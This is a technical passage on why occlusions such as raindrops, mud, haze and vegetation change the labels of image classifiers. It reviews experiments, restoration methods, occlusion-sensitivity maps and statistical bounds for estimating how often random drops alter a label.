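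Different networks also use different pixels. One ResNet18 correctly labelled 94.8 per cent of the images reduced to its own selected pixels, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from another random start, correctly labelled only 25.8 per cent of them. A raindrop that is harmless to one network may therefore cover pixels that another depends on.

Four participants classified 100 images at each level of masking. When they saw only the selected 5 per cent of pixels, they were right 19.2 per cent of the time. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average 9.1 per cent of the image to keep 90 per cent confidence, and these pixels were often near the border.

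Carter and colleagues argue that such small sets of pixels are real statistical patterns in the image datasets. They trained new networks on only the selected pixels and reached 92.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet20 and 71.4 per cent on ImageNet with Inception v3. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the first network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so their arrangement may reveal that prediction to the new network.

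### Labels that survive for the wrong reason

A drop can cover a whole object without changing the label if pixels elsewhere in the image are sufficient for the network to assign that label. In one ImageNet picture labelled "pizza", the sufficient pixels were mostly on the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Other sufficient subsets might lie on the objects themselves, so these examples show only some of the pixels the network could have used.

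Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues measured how often the background alone is enough for current types of model to label an image. They took images that came with an outline of the object and filled either the object or everything around it with an average colour.

| Model | Whole image (%) | Object covered (%) | Only the object visible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, full depth from the start | 78.8 | 15.4 | 57.8 |
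| Reconstruction, layers added during training | 79.7 | 17.9 | 63.7 |
| DINOv3 recipe, full depth from the start | 85.3 | 33.2 | 79.4 |
| DINOv3 recipe, layers added during training | 85.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 |

The first model with the DINOv3 recipe named the covered object correctly in a third of the images, far more often than it would by guessing among 1,000 classes. Some of this success may come from the outline of the covered area, which can still show the object's shape. A rectangular cover would remove that clue, though it would also hide more of the background. The model's accuracy with only the object visible and its accuracy with only the rest of the picture visible add up to 112.6 per cent, so it must have classified at least 12.6 per cent of the images correctly in both conditions.

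Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues count the increase from 33.2 to 37.1 per cent as better robustness to missing evidence. It could be a disadvantage for a camera that has to detect stop signs, because a network that infers a sign from the surrounding street may also report one where none exists. Accuracy with only the object visible rose too, so the newer training didn't simply make the network rely on the background instead of the object.

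Training with occlusions may teach a network to use more of the object or, when the occlusions hide the object, to use the background. Fong and Vedaldi (2019), in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, wanted to correct "lazy" networks that, for example, recognise a cat by its face and neglect its body. They trained ResNet-50 on pairs of identical images, one of them with random squares missing. Accuracy on clean images rose from 76.4 to 77.0 per cent, and the saliency maps tended to cover more of the object. They didn't test the network on occluded images.

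An unchanged label therefore does not by itself show that the network recognised the object. A simple check is to cover the whole object whenever the label remains unchanged with the object partly covered. Suppose mud leaves the label unchanged on 90 of 100 road signs, and on 30 of those the label also remains unchanged when a plain rectangle hides the whole sign. For these 30, the surroundings were enough to produce the label. Only the other 60 give any evidence that the network was still using the sign, and that evidence is uncertain because the rectangle itself may have caused some of the label changes.

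## Why some occlusions change the label, and what each cause allows to be repaired

An occlusion changes the label when it lowers the margin below zero. It can do this by removing evidence for the correct class, adding false evidence for another class, or being unlike anything in the network's training data. Software can paint over false evidence, and training can include similar occlusions, but neither recovers detail that never reached the sensor. A single drop can do all three at once, so separating the causes requires experiments that vary one and keep the others fixed.

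### Lost evidence

Suppose two versions of a car differ only in their headlamps, and mud covers the lamps. Photographs of the two versions are then identical, although most of the car is visible. If both versions are equally common, no classifier can be right on more than half of such photographs. In the grid of 49 cells, the margin between the two versions comes entirely from the few cells that contain the lamps, because the doors and wheels are the same on both. If the alternative label were a bus, the doors and wheels would also contribute to the margin, and the mud would probably not change the label.

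Classifiers should therefore fail on fine-grained classes, such as car models or dog breeds, when less of the object is covered than it takes to make them fail on coarse ones. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) give the same reason for studying fine-grained classes, that an occluder leaves fewer of the details that separate them. But they tested only 196 types of car, with no coarser classes for comparison, so their results don't show how large the difference is.

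Information theory puts a general limit on repairs. Let y be the class, x the photograph and z any processed version computed from x alone, for example with the mud digitally removed. The data processing inequality is

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a matching result for errors between two classes: the best possible classifier for z makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier for x. The reason is short. Anyone with a good rule for z can apply it to x by doing the processing first, so the best rule for x can't be worse. Nothing in this argument depends on there being only two classes.

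A program that removes the mud may still draw a convincing pair of headlamps, but it bases them on the cars in its training photographs, not on this car. If 80 per cent of such cars have round lamps, a program that always draws round lamps is right 80 per cent of the time. A classifier that ignored the lamps and always named the more common version would be right equally often.

That leaves cleaning the lens, taking another view or withholding an answer. Another view helps only if it shows the missing part. Ingold, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Computational imaging through turbid, bubbly and flowing water near the telescope*, photographed displayed pictures through a 25 mm layer of water in front of a telescope. A classifier that used a single frame and one that used eight successive frames were each right on 96.76 per cent of the pictures. That left little room for improvement. The water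 was also so close to the telescope that it degraded the whole picture almost evenly, and it probably changed too little over the eight frames for one frame to show what another had lost.

The label is more likely to be recoverable when the occlusion is drops on a windscreen, since a sign moves across the picture as the car approaches and may come out from behind a drop. A second camera with its own lens also helps. If drops cover the decisive digit 5 per cent of the time for each camera, independently, they cover it for both only 0.25 per cent of the time. The true figure would be higher, because heavy rain would make both cameras more likely to be blocked at once.

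Withholding a label makes sense when a wrong one would do much more harm than none. Suppose the harm of giving no label is 1 and the harm of a wrong label is 10. If a label has a chance p of being right, the expected harm of giving it is 10·(1 − p), so withholding it is better whenever p is below 90 per cent. For the photographs with the muddy headlamps, p is only 50 per cent. This rule works only if the estimate of p is realistic, and a network trained on clean photographs may assign a high probability to a label based on very little evidence.

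### False evidence from the occluder

In the even grid, each of the 49 cells contributes 2 units to the margin. When an occluder covers 12 cells, the other 37 still contribute 74 units, so the label holds if the covered cells contribute nothing. But the network also computes features from the occluder, and these can count against the label. If each covered cell contributes c units, the total is 74 + 12c, and the label changes once c falls below about −6.2, which is opposite in sign to a clear cell's contribution and about three times as large.

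With m cells covered, the threshold is −2·(49 − m)/m. It is −17.6 for five cells, −2.1 for 24 and −0.45 for 40. An occluder that looks slightly like another class will therefore change the label only if it is large. That class need not be the original rival. A branch across a car may add little to the score of a similar car but a lot to the score of "greenhouse", if that is one of the classes.

Separating false evidence from lost evidence requires keeping the covered area the same and changing only what fills it. Gijzen and colleagues did this with the car photographs. They generated random, smooth-edged masks and filled them either with plain grey or with vegetation, smoke or rubble cut out of real photographs. Their classifier, which they had trained only on clean cars, was the vision transformer DINOv2 with a small network on top that chose the type of car.

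Vegetation and rubble lowered the classifier's accuracy more than grey or smoke did. The same part of the car was visible with every filling, so lost evidence can't explain the difference. Kassaw and colleagues had found something similar with zebra-patterned and black boxes. Grey is not perfectly neutral, because its edges can also produce features, so the comparison, if anything, understates the harm from the other fillings.

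Gijzen and colleagues also produced saliency maps from the last layer of DINOv2. With grey masks, the maps stayed mostly on the visible parts of the car, but with vegetation or rubble they often shifted towards the occluder. They support this with example pictures and do not report how far or how often the maps moved.

### Painting over the occluder

The remedy, also called OASIC, turns every occluder into a grey one. It first finds the occluder with a program called AnomalyDINO, which stores the features of one clean reference photograph per type of car. The program scores each part of a new photograph from 0 to 1 by how much it differs from these stored features. Leaves, smoke and rubble all score high because they look unlike a clean car, so OASIC can find them without a list of occluder types.

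The method then needs a threshold to decide which scores count as occluded. It chooses a separate one for each photograph with Otsu's method, which divides the scores into a low and a high group and picks the threshold t that maximises

ω₀(t)·ω₁(t)·(μ₀(t) − μ₁(t))²

Here ω₀ and ω₁ are the shares of pixels in the two groups, and μ₀ and μ₁ are their mean scores. If 70 per cent of the pixels score around 0.2 and 30 per cent around 0.8, a threshold between the two clusters gives 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.076. A higher threshold that only a third of the occluded pixels exceed gives about 0.02, so the method selects the first. OASIC paints every pixel above the threshold mid-grey (127) and leaves the others unchanged.

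Next, it estimates the coverage as the mean score over the whole photograph. In the example this is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, somewhat above the true 0.30, because clean pixels don't score exactly zero. Gijzen and colleagues still found the mean good enough to choose among 11 versions of the classifier. They trained each version on cars with random grey areas that covered anything from none of the image to a set maximum. The maximums were 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent, and each version did best at coverages near its maximum. OASIC uses the version whose maximum is closest to the estimate, which in the example is the one for 40 per cent.

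Gijzen and colleagues measured success by the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. OASIC's area was 23.7 points larger than that of a classifier trained only on clean cars, and 18.5 points larger than that of a classifier trained on cars behind vegetation, without any grey painting. Training on vegetation alone therefore added only 5.2 points. Painting a photograph grey can't add information about the car, so the vegetation-trained classifier must have made poor use of the parts that were still visible.

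The gains come partly from the grey paint, which removes the misleading texture and replaces an occluder that may be new to the classifier with one used in training, and partly from choosing among the 11 versions. Gijzen and colleagues tested the painting and the choice of version separately and report that each contributed. This supports their claim that occluders add false evidence more strongly than the saliency maps alone do.

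An occluder gets harder to locate as it covers more of the image. At 20 per cent coverage, AnomalyDINO scored an occluded pixel higher than a clear one in about 95 per cent of random comparisons. At 80 per cent coverage, this fell to 67 per cent for vegetation and 58 per cent for rubble, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. OVSeg, a program that looks for whatever a written prompt names, reached 74 per cent on vegetation at this coverage, although Gijzen and colleagues describe AnomalyDINO as consistently better.

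Otsu's method divides the scores into two groups even when there is no occluder, so OASIC would paint parts of a clean photograph grey. Grey paint also suits mud or leaves better than water. A film of dirt with an opacity of 0.3 leaves 70 per cent of the contrast between neighbouring pixels, and painting the area grey removes it.

### Unfamiliar images

A network can also misclassify a photograph that still contains enough evidence for the correct label and in which nothing resembles another class. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018) give the clearest numbers in *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?*. They added haze to photographs from 257 classes using a formula like the one for distant rain, in which a fraction e^(−β·d) of the light gets through from a scaled distance d. In their heaviest haze, with β = 5, an object at d = 0.5 keeps about 8 per cent of its contrast.

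AlexNet, trained on clear photographs, correctly labelled 71.7 per cent of clear test images but only 21.7 per cent of those in the heaviest haze. When Pei and colleagues trained it on images with the same haze instead, it reached 51.9 per cent. The test images were equally hazy both times, so training recovered 30.2 of the 50 points lost without restoring any evidence. At most 19.8 points can be due to details that the haze hid from this network. Haze covers an image evenly and does not resemble any object, so false evidence probably played a small part. The same explanation applies to Carter and colleagues' improvement from 10 to about 50 per cent by training on random 5 per cent samples of pixels.

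For real drops, the best evidence is the training experiment by Liu and colleagues. In each pass through the training data, they turned a random half of the images into AdvRD images, which contain simulated drops, and kept the other half clean. The table gives the results before and after this training. The last column is the share of images for which real drops on the moving pane caused a misclassification in at least one frame.

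| Images and network | Clean accuracy (%) | Misled by simulated drops (%) | Misled by real drops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General photographs, ResNet-50 | 76.1 → 73.4 | 64.5 → 29.0 | 92 → 69 |
| Chinese road signs, ResNet-18 | 98.1 → 99.7 | 72.6 → 18.2 | 54 → 27 |
| German road signs, ResNet-18 | 97.5 → 99.0 | 66.6 → 23.5 | 59 → 37 |

Liu and colleagues don't state how many images they filmed. All six rates for real drops are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 images per collection. If so, each improvement is still more than three times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance.

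The training helped less against real drops than against simulated ones. Failures with simulated drops fell by 55 to 75 per cent, and failures with real drops by 25 to 50 per cent. Some of this gap comes from counting a whole video as a failure after one wrong frame, which makes improvements look smaller. The rest may come from differences between AdvRD's drops and real ones.

After training with drops, accuracy on clean images fell by 2.8 points for general photographs but rose for both collections of signs. On the Chinese signs, the error rate fell from 1.9 to 0.3 per cent, which surprised Liu and colleagues. Extra training may account for part of the rise in accuracy, since they describe no comparison with a network trained for equally long without drops.

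The experiment also does not prove that unfamiliarity caused the errors. Training with drops may get a network used to their appearance, but it may also teach the network to ignore their false evidence or to use more parts of a sign. The experiment does show that many of the original errors were avoidable, because the improved networks have no more information about the signs than the old ones.

Training a network to withstand one kind of disturbance doesn't always protect it against others. Liu and colleagues also tested networks that other researchers had trained to withstand faint, tailored changes to every pixel. They simulated random patterns of drops and kept any that caused an error, without using the network's internal calculations. The drops misled the ordinary version of Inception-ResNet-v2 on 47.6 per cent of the images and the specially trained version on 52.4 per cent, so in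 this test the training that helps against faint noise gave no protection against drops.

### Training with blank squares

A simpler training method hides random squares of each image behind an average colour. It needs no simulator and works on any collection of photographs. Fong and Vedaldi studied two versions. Hide-and-Seek divides the image into a 4 × 4 grid and hides cells at random, while Cutout places squares anywhere. The best Hide-and-Seek setting, which hid half the cells on average, produced the rise to 77.0 per cent mentioned earlier for ResNet-50 on clean images. The best Cutout setting, with six squares of 84 × 84 pixels, reached 77.25 per cent.

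Hide-and-Seek helped ResNet-50 when the covered and complete copies of each image were in the same batch. When the network saw each image once per pass, sometimes covered and sometimes not, it mostly did worse than with ordinary training. Cutout worked about as well when every copy in the batch was covered, so the complete copy was not essential. Part of the benefit comes from repeating images within a batch. With four separately cropped copies of each image, accuracy was 77.7 per cent without any covered squares and 77.8 per cent with them.

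Network size also limited the benefit. Neither method improved AlexNet's accuracy, which fell as the squares covered more of the image. Fong and Vedaldi suggest using the best amount of hiding as a measure of how much occlusion a network can handle, which would be about 10 per cent for AlexNet and 50 per cent for ResNet-50. Their tests can't confirm this because the test images were all unoccluded, and the amount of hiding that most improves accuracy on clean images may not be the amount of occlusion a network can handle at test time.

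The experiment does show that such training can leave accuracy on clean images intact, at least for a large enough network. Even networks trained only on incomplete images reached 77.75 per cent on complete ones. OASIC provides better evidence about robustness to actual occluders, since it found that training with grey areas worked in combination with painting the occluder grey. Training with blank squares alone teaches a network to classify from less of the image, but the squares contain none of the texture, blur or refracted scenery that a leaf or a drop adds.

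### What a shifted attention map can prove

Liu and colleagues explain the errors differently. They compared class activation maps, a type of saliency map, for clean images, images with AdvRD drops and images with real drops that had misled a network. The drops changed the maps a great deal, although the objects still looked complete and clear. They infer that the drops mislead the network by disturbing its attention, and that degraded image quality may not be the main reason for the errors.

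The way these maps are computed makes the inference doubtful. In a network such as ResNet-50, the map for a class shows how much each cell adds to that class's score, which is the same product of weights and features as in the earlier formula for the margin. The margin is therefore the average difference between the predicted class's map and its rival's map, plus a constant. A drop that changes the label must change at least one of the two maps, whatever the reason, so a changed map doesn't by itself show whether the drop hid a detail or added a false one.

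Programs that display such maps can exaggerate the shift. They often draw the map for whichever class the network predicts. Suppose a clear cell has the value 6 for "bus" and 4 for "lorry", both before and after a drop lands elsewhere. If the label changes from bus to lorry, the displayed value for this cell falls from 6 to 4, although neither of its values has changed. Programs also usually rescale each map to its highest value. If that value was 6 and the cell under the drop then rises to 12, a cell that stays at 6 goes from full brightness to half.

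Maps can also shift without any error. In the study by King and colleagues, coloured or black stripes changed most of the active area in a transformer's map, but the labels were still correct. The examples from Liu and colleagues include only drops that changed the label. Connecting shifts with errors would require comparing such drops with others of similar size that left the label unchanged.

A raindrop can also remove most of the evidence a network uses while the sign still looks complete to a person. Carter and colleagues found networks relying on small groups of pixels that meant nothing to people, and a drop can cover those pixels.

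An intervention would be more informative. In a vision transformer, one can store the attention weights and patch contents from an image with and without a drop, then combine the weights from one version with the contents from the other. Suppose the object's patches contribute 10 units to the margin, the background contributes 0, and the patch under the drop contributes 0 when clean and −8 when wet. Their respective attention weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the clean image, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 with the drop.

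| Attention weights | Patch contents | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 7.0 |
| clean | with drop | 6.2 |
| with drop | clean | 2.0 |
| with drop | with drop | −3.6 |

In this example, the label changes only when the shifted attention and the false evidence occur together. In another network, one of them might be enough. The maps would look equally disturbed in both cases, so only the mixed rows could distinguish them. ResNets have no attention weights of this kind, but one can replace the features of the cells under the drop with those from the clean image, or with zeros. If zeros restore the label, the drop was adding false evidence. If only the clean features restore it, the label depended on what the drop had hidden. Liu and colleagues did not try such replacements, so disturbed attention remains only a possible cause.

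### Removing haze before classification

Cleaning up an image before classifying it can help real classifiers, although the data processing inequality rules out any benefit for a perfect one. Turgeman and Tirer note that processing will help a classifier trained on clean images if it makes unfamiliar images look more like the training images. They also prove that it can help even without a mismatch between training and test images, when labelled examples are scarce.

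In their model, each image is a list of d numbers, scattered around one of two opposite means. The classifier estimates the means from N examples per class and chooses the nearer one. If S is the squared length of each mean divided by the variance of the scatter, the chance of an error is approximately

Q( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4S·N²)) )

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds t. With S = 4, d = 1,000 and ten examples per class, the formula gives an error rate of about 30 per cent. Processing that shortens the list to 100 numbers, without losing any of the difference between the means, lowers it to 10 per cent. With 1,000 examples per class, the same processing only lowers it from 3.0 to 2.3 per cent, which is also the best possible rate. The processing can be learned from unlabelled images, so it supplies general knowledge about images that a classifier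 with few examples hasn't acquired.

Haze removal fits this account. Pei and colleagues tested eight removal methods with three convolutional networks. For AlexNet trained on clear photographs, the best method raised accuracy in the heaviest haze from 21.7 to 42.5 per cent, but training on hazy images gave 51.9 per cent without any removal. Removing haze from both the training and the test images gave about the same accuracy as leaving it in both. The pattern held for 4,610 real hazy photographs in 20 classes, and also when the training images had a mixture of haze levels, as they would outdoors.

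Removing haze therefore helped a network that had not been trained on hazy images but did little for one that had. Dehazing is a reasonable choice when nobody can retrain the classifier. However, this experiment used old methods and networks, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might change the result.

They also found that dehazed pictures that looked better to people were not classified noticeably better than those that looked worse. They ranked the eight methods by AlexNet's accuracy and by two common measures of similarity to the clear original. The correlation between the rankings varied from −0.52 to 0.69 across the haze levels and measures, and with only eight methods, none of these values is clearly different from zero.

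### Water close to the lens

Ingold and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with real water. They used clear water (still or moving), water clouded with milk and water with air bubbles, in seven combinations. They trained a ResNet-50 on frames from all seven to sort pictures into five categories: clothing, artwork, cars, dishes and furniture. It classified 96.76 per cent of the test pictures correctly from one raw frame and 97.22 per cent after a restoration network had combined and cleaned eight frames. With 72 pictures and three training runs, these percentages correspond to 209 and 210 correct answers out of 216.

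The milky water reduced the contrast of a test pattern by a factor of four to five but left its fine structure recognisable. A classifier trained on such frames can presumably adjust to low contrast, which would explain why cleaning the frames first did not improve classification. The task was also easy, with only five very different categories, and a harder one might have revealed a difference.

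Bubbles in otherwise clear, moving water were an exception. Restoration raised accuracy on these pictures from 80.7 to 91.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval for the gain of 3.3 to 18.7 points. Like raindrops, bubbles bend light and change the blur of the picture rather than just lowering its contrast, so this result may be a better guide to raindrops than the overall average. But it is based on 50 pictures and compares one raw frame with a restoration made from eight, so part of the gain could come from the additional frames.

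Restoration can also add false detail. Ingold and colleagues photographed a star-shaped test pattern through cloudy water and through clear water. The unrestored average of eight cloudy-water frames had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the clear photograph. After restoration by a network trained only on photographs of a screen, the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.47. The network had also filled uniform areas with a grainy texture that the water had not produced and that could mislead a classifier. Adding simulated images to the training data largely prevented this.

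### Restoration made for the classifier

Newer methods train the restoration to improve recognition. *UniRestore* (2025) used a ResNet-50 classifier to guide the training of its restoration network. It reports that methods designed for human viewers helped classification only a little, while its own method improved accuracy on bird photographs by 20.01 per cent for ResNet-50 and 15.96 per cent for a vision transformer. *UniRestore* did not use the transformer in training, so the restored pictures must contain something useful to more than one kind of network.

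*TaskIR* (Tu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) restores images using feedback from several recognition tasks at once. It first makes an ordinary restoration, then predicts how a recognition network's internal features would differ between this restoration and a perfect picture, and corrects the restoration accordingly. A further step sets how much of each correction to apply, because features that are useful for recognition can spoil parts of the picture that were already good.

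Restoration without this kind of guidance can make recognition worse. In a person-matching test, *Restore What Matters* (2026) found that ordinary restoration lowered the share of searches with the right person among the top 20 from 87.2 to 86.5 per cent. Training restoration and recognition together raised it to 87.4 per cent. These differences are small, and identifying a person is a different task from naming an object, but the direction agrees with the haze results.

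There is little direct evidence on whether removing raindrops helps classifiers, because studies of drop removal often measure only how closely the result resembles the clean photograph. Li and Cao trained a network on 2,637 pairs of photographs taken through dirty and clean glass. On pictures with raindrops, it raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of similarity, from 24.8 to 29.9 decibels, which means that the mean squared error per pixel fell by about two thirds. A competing method scored lower on this measure but higher on one that compares local structure. Li and Cao did not test whether a classifier labelled more of the cleaned pictures correctly.

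Li and Cao's analysis suggests that repair could help a classifier when the occlusion is partly transparent. They show that removing such an occlusion amounts to sharpening a blurred picture, while removing an opaque one amounts to filling a hole from its surroundings. Sharpening uses light that came from the object, so it can make weak evidence usable for a classifier trained on clean pictures. Filling a hole can only produce a plausible guess. If mud hides the first digit of an 80 sign and the program paints in a clean 3, the classifier will read 30 with high confidence, and nothing in the finished picture will show that the digit was missing.

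## Predicting which occlusions will change the label, and how often

How well anyone can predict a label change depends on the information available. With a clean photograph, a tester can cover one part after another and see where the label changes. A drop simulator also lets the tester estimate how often random drops change it. On the road, the system has to assess whether the label is reliable using only a photograph that already has drops in it.

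### Sliding a patch over a clean image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at every position. Let m(x) be the margin, always calculated for the clean image's label, so that it becomes negative when the label changes. If x⁽ᵖ⁾ is the image with the patch at position p, the sensitivity at p is

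S(p) = m(x) − m(x⁽ᵖ⁾)

The label changes wherever S(p) is larger than m(x). For each position of the square, Zeiler and Fergus mapped the probability of the correct class, instead of the margin, and the most probable label. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the label was "Pomeranian" for most positions. It became "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face but not the ball.

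In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car, the feature with the strongest response in the last convolutional layer was the text on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A drop therefore doesn't always do the most harm where the network responds most strongly. Zeiler and Fergus published maps for only three photographs, too few to measure how often the two places differ.

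Fleuret notes in *Visualizing the processing in the input* that the method needs one run of the classifier for each position, and ideally as many positions as there are pixels. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels fits into a 224 × 224 image in 205² = 42,025 positions. At 1,000 images per second, the full map takes 42 seconds. Moving the patch four pixels at a time reduces this to 2,704 positions and less than three seconds, but can miss a harmful position between two steps. Each combination of image, network and drop size needs its own map.

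### Estimating the effect from the gradient

The gradient of the margin is a list with one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which the margin changes when that value changes slightly. Multiplying these rates by the changes an occluder makes gives an estimate of its effect:

m(x') − m(x) ≈ ∇m(x)·(x' − x)

A program can calculate the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network. It can then estimate the effect of a drop at each of the 42,025 positions with simple sums, without running the classifier again.

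The gradient-based estimate is reliable only for small changes. Most convolutional networks replace negative values with zero at many points, so the margin consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. The gradient describes only the piece containing the clean image, and a dark speck on a white sign usually moves the image across many kinks. Suppose a pixel has the value x = 0.8, and one part of the network uses it to contribute 10·max(0, x − 0.6) to the margin, while another contributes 5 − max(0, 5 − 10x).

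| Occluder | New pixel value | First part: estimated change | First part: true change | Second part: estimated change | Second part: true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin black film, opacity 0.1 | 0.72 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Opaque black dirt | 0 | −8 | −2 | 0 | −5 |

Both estimates are exact for the thin film. For the opaque dirt, the first estimate is four times too large because the contribution can't fall below zero. The second predicts no loss, because at 0.8 the pixel is brighter than it needs to be and a slight change has no effect. The nearest rival can also change between x and x', which the gradient at x doesn't reflect.

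Averaging the gradient along a straight line from the clean image to the occluded one would give the correct result, but it takes many passes through the network, and running the classifier on the occluded image takes only one. The gradient is therefore more useful for choosing which positions to test. In *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023) warn that gradients are noisy and do not always identify the most relevant features, so they use them only to decide where to put their masks, then run the network on the masked images. This method can still miss positions like the second part of the example, where the gradient is zero but the true loss is large.

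### Why the effects of several drops do not add up

A sliding patch tests one occluder at a time, whereas rain leaves many drops. Suppose a network can recognise a stop sign either by its letters or by its outline. Let a and b be 1 when the letters and the outline are visible and 0 when something covers them, and let the margin be

m = 10·max(a, b) − 4

The margin is 6 on the clean image and stays at 6 when either the letters or the outline is covered. Covering both lowers it to −4 and changes the label. A sliding-patch map gives each place a sensitivity of zero, so adding the two scores wrongly predicts that covering both is harmless. The opposite error occurs when a feature needs two parts at once, like the wheel and window in an earlier example. Each part then gets the full score, and the sum counts the same loss twice.

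Random masks reveal some of these combinations. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, describe RISE, which covers an image with many random patterns and scores each region using the classifier's outputs for the covered images. If the patterns cover the letters half the time and, independently, the outline half the time, the average margin is 6 with the letters visible and 1 with the letters covered. The difference of 5 shows that the letters matter, which the sliding patch missed. But 5 is still wrong for a single drop on the letters, which does not lower the margin. No single score per region can be right for both that drop and a pair of drops covering the letters and the outline.

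Testing every pair of drop positions is possible for one image. The 2,704 positions from before form about 3.7 million pairs, which take about an hour to test at 1,000 images per second. Testing every triple would take 38 days. Searches that place one drop at a time, such as the one by Guesmi and colleagues, avoid testing every combination but can miss harmful ones. To predict the effect of twenty drops, it is simpler to sample complete arrangements of twenty and run the classifier on each.

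### What to put in the patch

Another weakness of the grey square is that networks rarely see one during training, so a drop in the score may come from the missing part of the object or from the square's strange appearance. Valois and colleagues point out that a standard occlusion map can't separate the two causes. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a variant by Zhou and colleagues that fills the patch with random pixel values, but random pixels are hardly more natural.

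Qiu and colleagues correct for unfamiliar images by giving each masked image an inlier score between 0 and 1. Let h be the highest similarity between an image's features and the weights of any class. The score is

s = (h_masked − h_grey) / (h_clean − h_grey)

where h_grey is the value for a completely grey image. If h is 0.8 for the clean image, 0.2 for the grey one and 0.5 for the masked one, s is 0.5. The method multiplies the classifier's probability by s, so a confident prediction of 0.9 on this masked image counts as only 0.45. Qiu and colleagues report that this improved three common types of saliency map.

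Valois and colleagues instead apply ordinary training augmentations, such as rotations and colour shifts, to the image with and without each mask, and measure how far the mask moves the resulting features. This makes the map less dependent on one artificial image. However, features can move a long way without changing the label, for instance when the scores of all classes fall together.

Both methods aim to explain the prediction for the clean image, so it makes sense for them to reduce the effect of the unfamiliar mask. But a prediction of what a raindrop will do should include this effect, because the drop may be unfamiliar to the network too, and the network will have to classify the image without any correction. The best filling is therefore the occluder itself. Unlike a grey square, a drop can leave part of a digit's contrast intact or add a bright rim that looks like part of another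 digit. Since drops differ, each position needs several of them. Ten simulated drops at each of the 2,704 positions would take 27 seconds per image, which is still practical.

### How often random drops change the label

A map shows where a drop would be harmful but not how often drops land there. The simplest way to find out is to draw arrangements from a simulator and count label changes. Suppose each draw changes the label of a given image with an unknown probability p. The chance that n independent draws all leave the label unchanged is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester sees no change, the 95 per cent upper bound for p is the value at which this result would have had a chance of only 5 per cent:

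(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 0.99 per cent for 300 draws and 0.10 per cent for 3,000. For n draws, it is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the bound, more than 95 per cent of such tests would have produced at least one label change.

When k of the n draws change the label, the bound is the value of p that solves

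Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. With one change in 300 draws, the bound rises from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent. The tester has to fix the number of draws in advance. Someone who throws away a test with one label change and starts again until 300 draws in a row succeed can get a bound of 1 per cent for almost any image. Successive frames of one video don't count as separate draws either.

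Testing many images makes a false assurance more likely. If a tester calculates a separate 95 per cent bound for each of 100 images, about five of the bounds could be wrong. To be 95 per cent sure that all 100 bounds hold, the tester can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/100. Showing a rate below 1 per cent then takes 757 draws per image without a label change, instead of 299. The result combines a rate of label changes, the confidence in that rate and often the share of images that pass. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) criticises the wording of such guarantees, in which one probability refers to another, and argues for a cleaner definition.

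An average over all images is easier to estimate. The tester can draw 3,000 images at random and test each with one arrangement of drops. If no label changes, the average rate is below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains that a few fragile images contribute most of such an average, so special methods for rare events are usually unnecessary. But the average can be low even when some images are very fragile. If one image in 2,000 changed its label under every arrangement and the others never did, the average would be only 0.05 per cent.

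### When the bound stops applying

The bound of 0.1 per cent is valid only for the distribution that produced the draws. Suppose a simulator never makes drops wider than 30 pixels, but 5 per cent of real wet photographs contain a wider one, and the label changes in half of those photographs. The real rate is then at least 2.5 per cent, even if no simulated draw changed the label. More draws would tighten the bound only for the simulator's distribution.

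If no set of drop arrangements is more than c times as likely in reality as in the simulator, the real rate of label changes is at most c times the simulated rate. With c = 5, a bound of 0.1 per cent on the simulated rate becomes a bound of 0.5 per cent on the real rate. No such c exists for the wide drops, because the simulator never produces them. None of the realism tests described earlier, including the comparison of features for AdvRD, measures c.

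Most existing work on sampling deals with disturbances other than occlusions. Zhao lists 15 studies that estimate how often random changes alter a network's output. Twelve use noise within a small bound, two use changes such as rotation and shifting, and one alters the text given to an image generator. The binomial bound doesn't depend on the kind of change, so it works for raindrops without adjustment, but the more elaborate methods in those studies may not transfer as easily.

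### Estimating very rare label changes

Plain sampling needs many draws when label changes are rare. With n draws and a true rate of p, the relative error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(n·p), so an error of 10 per cent requires about 100/p draws. That is 100,000 draws if the label changes in one draw in 1,000, and ten million if it changes in one in 100,000. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes ten million draws as impractical even for a single image classifier.

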